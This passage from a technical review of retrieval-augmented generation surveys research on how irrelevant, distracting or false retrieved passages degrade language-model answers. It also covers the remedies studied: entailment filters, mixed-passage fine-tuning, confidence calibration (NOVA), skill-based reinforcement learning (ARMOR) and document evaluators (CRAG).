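| Bamboogle | 47.4 | 62.7 | 26.3 | 55.2 | 47.4 |
| StrategyQA | 65.6 | 59.6 | 52.7 | 66.2 | 65.6 |
| Fermi | 27.7 | 25.6 | 13.8 | 27.4 | 27.7 |

Random passages lowered the model's scores by 8 to 21 points. Even the top search result lowered them on the two sets with implicit steps.

Copying from the passage explains only some of these errors. Yoran and colleagues read 240 cases in which the model succeeded without retrieval and failed with it. On Natural Questions, the wrong answer appeared in the passage 77% of the time with low-ranked search results, but only 37% of the time with random passages. On 2WikiMQA with random passages, most errors arose in the sub-questions. In 37% of all runs in that setting, the model reached no answer within five steps, usually because it had entered a loop. These failures seem to come more from disrupted reasoning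 than from trusting a claim in the passage.

The loss also depended on the worked examples in the prompt. When those examples contained no passages, a random passage lowered the Natural Questions score by only 1.4 points. When every example included the top search result, a random passage lowered it by 12.4 points. Six examples with helpful passages were apparently enough to make the model rely on useless ones. Yoran and colleagues call this "over-utilization of irrelevant context".

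Their filter uses a separate, much smaller model of 407 million parameters that judges entailment, meaning whether a statement follows from a text. The main model answers twice, once with the passages $R$ and once without them. The system then returns

$$a=\begin{cases}a_R & \text{if } P(\text{entailed}\mid R,q_j,a_j)\ge 0.5 \text{ for every } j\\ a_0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $a_R$ is the answer with passages, $a_0$ is the closed-book answer, and each pair $(q_j,a_j)$ is a question and answer from the model's reasoning, including the final one.

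The filter almost completely removed the harm from random passages, but it also removed much of the benefit from good ones. On 2WikiMQA, the top result was worth 21 points without the filter and 7 with it. If a share $f$ of searches return a random passage and the rest return one as good as the top result, the filter raises the average on 2WikiMQA only when

$$39.0(1-f)+32.0f>53.1(1-f)+17.5f,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad f>0.49$$

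On Natural Questions the threshold is lower, about 0.33. On StrategyQA the filter helps at any value of $f$.

The filter lowers accuracy so much on 2WikiMQA because the entailment model gave a probability below one third to 83% of the questions, and retrieval improved accuracy on those by 12 points. For each question set, Yoran and colleagues examined 25 cases in which the score was low but retrieval had helped. In about half of them, the entailment model had made a mistake. In at least a third of the others, the answer was correct but did not follow directly from the passage, which can happen when the main model combines the passage with information it learned in training.

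The experiment included no false passages, and the filter would do little against them. For example, the passage "The capital of France is Tokyo" entails the answer "Tokyo", so the filter would accept it and the system would return "Tokyo".

### Fine-tuning on mixed passages

Yoran and colleagues then fine-tuned the same model on 1,000 questions from Natural Questions and about 400 to 500 from each of 2WikiMQA and StrategyQA. At every search step, the training example contained the top result, a low-ranked result or a random passage, chosen with equal probability. For comparison, they trained one version without passages and another with only top results. The table gives scores averaged over three training runs.

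| Question set and test passage | Trained without passages | Trained with top results only | Trained with the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, top result | 42.8 | 46.3 | 45.7 |
| Natural Questions, random passage | 31.1 | 31.4 | 33.8 |
| 2WikiMQA, top result | 64.6 | 66.7 | 66.9 |
| 2WikiMQA, random passage | 40.4 | 37.5 | 41.6 |
| StrategyQA, top result | 67.1 | 69.0 | 70.1 |
| StrategyQA, random passage | 66.6 | 66.9 | 69.9 |

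Training with top results alone produced nearly all the improvement on top results, which suggests that familiarity with the format helps. It did little or nothing for random passages, and on 2WikiMQA it left the model worse off than training without passages. Only training on the mixture helped with both. When given random passages, the model trained on the mixture scored within a point of what the no-passage model scored with no passage (34.1, 42.2 and 69.8), so it had almost completely learned to ignore them. Learning this didn't noticeably reduce its use of good passages.

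These comparisons support both explanations, but the differences are small, mostly two to four points. Fine-tuning without any passages made a much larger difference. On 2WikiMQA, a random passage lowered the prompted model's score by 14.5 points, but lowered the score of the model fine-tuned without passages by only 1.8. Learning the task itself, including how to write sub-questions and when to stop, evidently removed most of the harm. Some of the original harm therefore probably came from weak command of the format, as in the random-passage experiments where a revised prompt changed Llama 3's results.

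The researchers also tested the method on new kinds of questions by training on 2WikiMQA and StrategyQA and testing on Bamboogle and Fermi. With a random passage, the mixture-trained model scored 43.6 on Bamboogle, compared with 29.8 for the model trained without passages. With the top retrieved result, it scored 64.7, below the 68.9 that the untrained model reached with the best prompt. On Fermi, training on the mixture brought no clear gain. The noise in these tests still came from the same two sources as in training.

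In *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to dozens of passages at a time. They had found that adding passages to a prompt raises accuracy at first, then often lowers it. The fall was steeper with e5, a strong neural retriever, than with BM25, which matches words. In a controlled test with one correct passage, the irrelevant passages that e5 returned lowered accuracy more than BM25's did, and random ones lowered it least. This agrees with Amiraz and colleagues' finding that the most distracting passages are those a good retriever ranks highly.

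One of their remedies reorders the retrieved passages and requires no training. Models tend to use the start and end of a long input more than the middle, so the method puts the highest-ranked passages at the two ends, in the order $d_1,d_3,d_5,\ldots,d_6,d_4,d_2$. Reordering made little difference with a few passages but helped consistently with many.

Jin and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, Mistral Nemo 12B and Gemini 1.0 Pro to answer questions correctly from a full set of retrieved passages. They trained on questions from four datasets and tested on nine others. The tuned models beat the chat versions of the same models on every test set reported, and their accuracy fell less as the number of passages grew. But the chat models had different training overall, so some of the gap may reflect how well each model learned to give short answers. Jin and colleagues also compared the tuned models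 with models tuned on questions and answers alone, but this comparison is imperfect too because they tested those models without retrieval.

In a second version, the model learned to write a paragraph identifying the relevant passages before answering, using training examples written by Gemini 1.5 Pro. This version did even better on 1,000 questions from each of five datasets. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from practice at judging relevance explicitly, from having more text in which to reason, or from imitating a stronger model's examples.

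Jin and colleagues trained Gemma on passages from BM25, from e5 or from both, then tested it with those retrievers and two unfamiliar ones, Contriever and BGE. All three kinds of training helped with all four retrievers. But the model adapted better to Contriever when trained on passages from BM25, which returns similar results, and better to BGE when trained on passages from e5, which BGE resembles. Training on both worked best throughout. Models therefore seem to learn some general skills and some patterns specific to the retriever, so an operator who changes retrievers may lose some of the benefit. All the passages came from Wikipedia, and the researchers did not plant falsehoods in them.

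### Confidence that rises with useless text

A model that can't decide between passages could at least report that it is unsure. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, tested whether models do this by asking four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for an answer and a percentage of confidence. They measured the mismatch between confidence and accuracy with expected calibration error (ECE). A program sorts the answers into ten bins by stated confidence and computes

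$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{10}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

where $B_m$ is a bin, $N$ is the number of answers, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. If a model claims 90% confidence in every answer and gets 60% right, its ECE is 0.3. With real search results, every model's average was above 0.4.

To find the cause, the researchers combined a correct passage with two others. When the others were irrelevant, or on topic but unhelpful, average confidence rose, although they added no evidence. This resembles the effect of adding Shakespeare to a maths problem. When the others gave a false answer, the models settled on one side of the contradiction. Their confidence stayed about the same as with the correct passage alone, but it matched accuracy much less closely.

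Their method, NOVA, trains a model to follow three rules:

- If passages contradict each other, give the closed-book answer with its closed-book confidence.
- If some passages are irrelevant, answer as if they were absent.
- If no passage is helpful, answer from memory.

The training data started with questions from HotpotQA, each paired with three passages. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the false and useless passages. The model generated several responses to each question, in which it judged each passage, judged the passages as a group, answered the question and gave its confidence. The researchers kept responses whose judgements were correct and whose reasoning applied the right rule. For each question, they then chose the remaining response whose confidence was closest to 100% if its answer was right, or 0% if it was wrong. This left about 2,000 examples for fine-tuning.

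The table shows the average ECE over four question sets, where lower is better.

| Model | Plain prompt | Rules in the prompt | Trained on answers and confidence only | NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.411 | 0.314 | 0.353 | 0.266 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.366 | 0.323 | 0.315 | 0.264 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.407 | 0.373 | 0.440 | 0.311 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.437 | 0.388 | 0.517 | 0.344 |

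The average fell from 0.405 to 0.296, a drop of 10.9 points that Liu and colleagues report as the improvement. About half of the improvement came from stating the rules in the prompt, before any training. Training on answers and confidence alone did worse than NOVA for every model and worse than a plain prompt for the two DeepSeek models, so the passage judgements seem to matter.

An overconfident model can lower its ECE just by reporting lower confidence on every answer. The researchers therefore also measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Llama 3.1's score rose from 0.605 to 0.751 and the other three models improved by 0.02 to 0.07, so training did more than lower their confidence uniformly.

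The benefit also carried over to less familiar input. With five passages instead of three, average ECE on two question sets fell from 0.28 to 0.20. With real passages from the Contriever retriever, it fell from 0.49 to 0.30, even though the training passages had been synthetic. But Liu and colleagues cite a standard by which an ECE above 0.25 is unsatisfactory, and most of the trained models still exceeded that.

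The rule for contradictions could make a model discard a correct update. Suppose a model learned that a company is based in York, and a search returns a current page that lists Leeds and an old one that lists York. Under the rule, the model answers "York", even though the company is now based in Leeds. Liu and colleagues present NOVA as a way to improve confidence rather than accuracy, and they report that average accuracy held steady or improved for three of the four models.

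Their training set also never includes a false passage without the correct one, so the model can detect the conflict by comparing passages. If the Tokyo passage is retrieved alone, the model has only its own knowledge to check it against. The five-step prompt described earlier does target that case.

### Rewards for searching and for judging

In reinforcement learning with search, the model writes queries during its reasoning, receives documents and continues until it answers. A reward then adjusts the model. In simplified form, the update from one attempt is

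$$\hat A\sum_t m_t\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gave to token $y_t$, and $\hat A$ is positive if the attempt did better than average and negative if it did worse. The mask $m_t$ is 1 for tokens that the model wrote and 0 for retrieved ones.

Without the mask, a successful attempt would train the model to make the retrieved documents more probable, and a failed attempt would train it to make them less probable. Neither is useful, since the model did not choose those words. If a model writes 300 tokens and reads three 500-token documents, 83% of the terms in the sum concern retrieved text. Xue and colleagues found that training with code tools can still collapse despite masking.

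Despite the mask, the model still reads the documents before writing its next words, so training can change how it uses them. But if the reward depends only on the final answer and nearly all the training documents are accurate, a model that copies every claim will get almost the full reward. If 5% of the documents are misleading, better judgement can improve the outcome only in those cases, and, as in the puzzle games, the reward can reinforce that judgement only if the model already shows it often enough. Such training can therefore produce a model that searches well but hasn't learned to judge whether the text it finds is reliable.

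Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, rewarded the separate skills directly. They began with ordinary fine-tuning on worked examples, as a warm-up, and then used reinforcement learning on three skills:

- Deciding whether to search. If the model's closed-book answer is wrong, it earns 1 for searching and −1 for not searching. If that answer is right, it earns 0.5 for not searching and −0.5 for searching.
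- Classifying each document as useful, on topic but unhelpful, or irrelevant. The reward is $\tanh(6m)$, where $m$ is the probability of the correct label minus that of the most probable wrong label. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 give a reward of 0.83, and reversing them gives −0.83.
- Answering correctly from documents that include noise.

Each training round works on one skill. A scheduler favours the skill whose reward is furthest from its previous best, whether above or below, so a skill the model is forgetting also becomes more likely to get practice.

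Wang and colleagues also changed the comparison used to calculate $\hat A$. The usual method compares attempts at the same question, but the decision to search has only two options, and the researchers sampled only two attempts per question. If both attempts wrongly skip the search, they earn the same reward, so the difference is zero and the model learns nothing. ARMOR compares each attempt with the whole batch, so it penalizes both mistakes.

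The table shows results for Qwen3 1.7B, averaged over three sets of multi-step questions. GPT-5 scored the correctness of the answers.

| Method | Average correctness |
|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 38.9 |
| IRCoT, a prompt that alternates reasoning and search | 46.0 |
| Chain-of-Note, which has the model take notes on each document | 49.2 |
| Warm-up only | 52.2 |
| Reward for the final outcome only, usual comparison | 52.1 |
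| Three skills in a fixed order | 33.5 |
| Three skills in random order | 48.1 |
| ARMOR | 63.9 |

The paper reports a 38.8% improvement over the strongest baseline, but that figure uses IRCoT. Compared with Chain-of-Note, the improvement is about 30%.

Rewarding only the outcome did not improve the model beyond the warm-up, which fits the argument that such rewards do little to teach judgement. With separate rewards, training the skills in a fixed or random order left the model worse than after the warm-up. With the fixed order, it scored below ordinary RAG, which Wang and colleagues attribute to forgetting. The gains therefore depend on the scheduler, though these comparisons come from one very small model.

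In a comparison with ARMOR, Search-R1 scored 26.8, well below ordinary RAG. Search-R1 is a 2025 method that trains a model to search during its reasoning by rewarding outcomes. The low score probably means that the method worked poorly at this model size or in this setup, so it is weak evidence about search training in general.

Most of ARMOR's advantage came on the two question sets it had trained on. On HotpotQA, which was not in its training data, the Qwen model scored 57.7 compared with 55.4 for IRCoT, and the larger Llama 3.2 3B scored 66.9 compared with 60.1. In a separate test with five documents per question, ARMOR kept a correctness score of 69% when four of the five were noise.

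The question of when Ole Rynning's father was born shows what the classification skill adds. A model has to identify the father, Jens Rynning, and then find his birth date, 30 May 1778. The search also returned pages with the son's birth year, 1809. IRCoT retrieved the right page but was still misled by the son's date, while ARMOR set those pages aside.

The page with the son's date is accurate, and the model can reject it by checking whose date it gives. None of ARMOR's three labels covers a document that answers the question falsely. The reward for not searching protects the model indirectly, since a model that answers from memory never retrieves the false document. But it also discourages the model from looking for updates to facts it is confident in.

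### Grading documents before the model reads them

Instead of changing the language model, an operator can add a program that checks documents before the model answers. Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, trained an evaluator of 0.77 billion parameters to score how relevant each document is to the question. The system then compares the scores with an upper and a lower threshold:

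1. If at least one document scores above the upper threshold, the system keeps the retrieved documents and removes their irrelevant parts.
2. If all the documents score below the lower threshold, it discards them and searches the web instead.
3. In any other case, it combines the trimmed documents with web results.

With thresholds of 0.7 and 0.2, for example, scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 would lead to trimming, three scores of 0.1 would lead to a web search, and a best score of 0.5 would lead to both. In preliminary experiments without the combined option, Yan and colleagues found that the results depended heavily on the evaluator's accuracy. A wrong rejection discarded all the retrieved text, much as the entailment filter did on 2WikiMQA. Combining that text with web results in doubtful cases limits the loss.

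To trim a document, the program cuts it into strips of a few sentences, scores each strip with the same evaluator and joins the relevant ones in their original order. This resembles the condensing step in *Search-o1*, except that it selects existing text instead of writing new text. Selection can't introduce a new error in wording, but it can keep a claim and drop the strip that gives its date, as in the example about Vichy.

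For the web search, ChatGPT rewrites the question as keywords, and the system prefers pages from established sites such as Wikipedia. This preference is the only part of the design that addresses the reliability of sources. Yan and colleagues report that the method improved both ordinary RAG and a more advanced system on four datasets, covering short answers, biographies, health claims and multiple-choice science questions.

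The evaluator's top category is called "Correct", but it measures relevance. Its positive training examples were passages from the Wikipedia article on the question's subject, and its negative examples were other search results, which resembled the question but were not relevant. An evaluator trained this way learns to tell the Paris passage from the Lyon passage. Nothing in these examples would make it score the Tokyo passage lower than the Paris one, because both answer the question.

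To detect false passages, a filter needs information beyond a relevance score, such as stored knowledge, a second source or a record of which publishers have been reliable. According to Wang and colleagues, a 2025 method called TrustRAG clusters retrieved documents and uses the model's own assessment to remove misleading or malicious ones. This kind of check can compare a claim with what the model knows, but gaps and errors in that knowledge weaken it. It is therefore least dependable on recent events and obscure subjects, where people need retrieval most. The correction based on token probabilities in ClashEval had a similar drawback.

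### Resisting falsehoods and accepting new facts

A model can learn to resist irrelevant passages without making less use of good ones. The prompt contains everything needed to determine that the Lyon passage doesn't answer the question, so a model can learn to compare the two. Yoran and colleagues' training mixture improved or preserved scores with both kinds of passage. The large losses came from their filter, which replaced the whole answer whenever the passage did not fully support it.

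False passages are harder because, as in the head-office example, a false claim and a correct update can look identical to the model. Suppose a share $u$ of the passages that contradict a model are right, and the model's own answer is right in the remaining cases. Always following the passage gives an accuracy of $u$, and always answering from memory gives $1-u$. A model that always answers from memory is therefore right only 10% of the time if 90% of the contradictions are correct updates, as they might be in a search over recent news, but 90% of the time if 90% are planted falsehoods.

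A model therefore learns an assumption about $u$ from its training set, whether or not the designers intend one. In INFO-RAG's damaged sentences, a replaced word is always wrong, and in NOVA's training groups, the passage that contradicts the correct one is always false. Neither set contains a true passage that corrects an outdated belief. A model trained on such data could learn to distrust contradictions in general, and a test built the same way would not distinguish this from good judgement. A few false mentions had a similar side effect on Kim and colleagues' small models, which became worse at using correct passages.

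A model needs training examples of both accurate and inaccurate passages to learn more than a fixed level of suspicion. It also needs clues that separate them, such as a publication date, a named source or independent confirmation. Wikipedia sentences with random substitutions provide few such clues. Tests need the same variety. The distractor experiments of Yoran and colleagues, Jin and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues measured relevance, as did the tests of token-level decoding and of the modified attention fine-tuning described earlier. INFO-RAG's test with substituted answers comes closer, but a full test would also supply true passages that contradict the model's closed-book answers and count how often the model accepts them.
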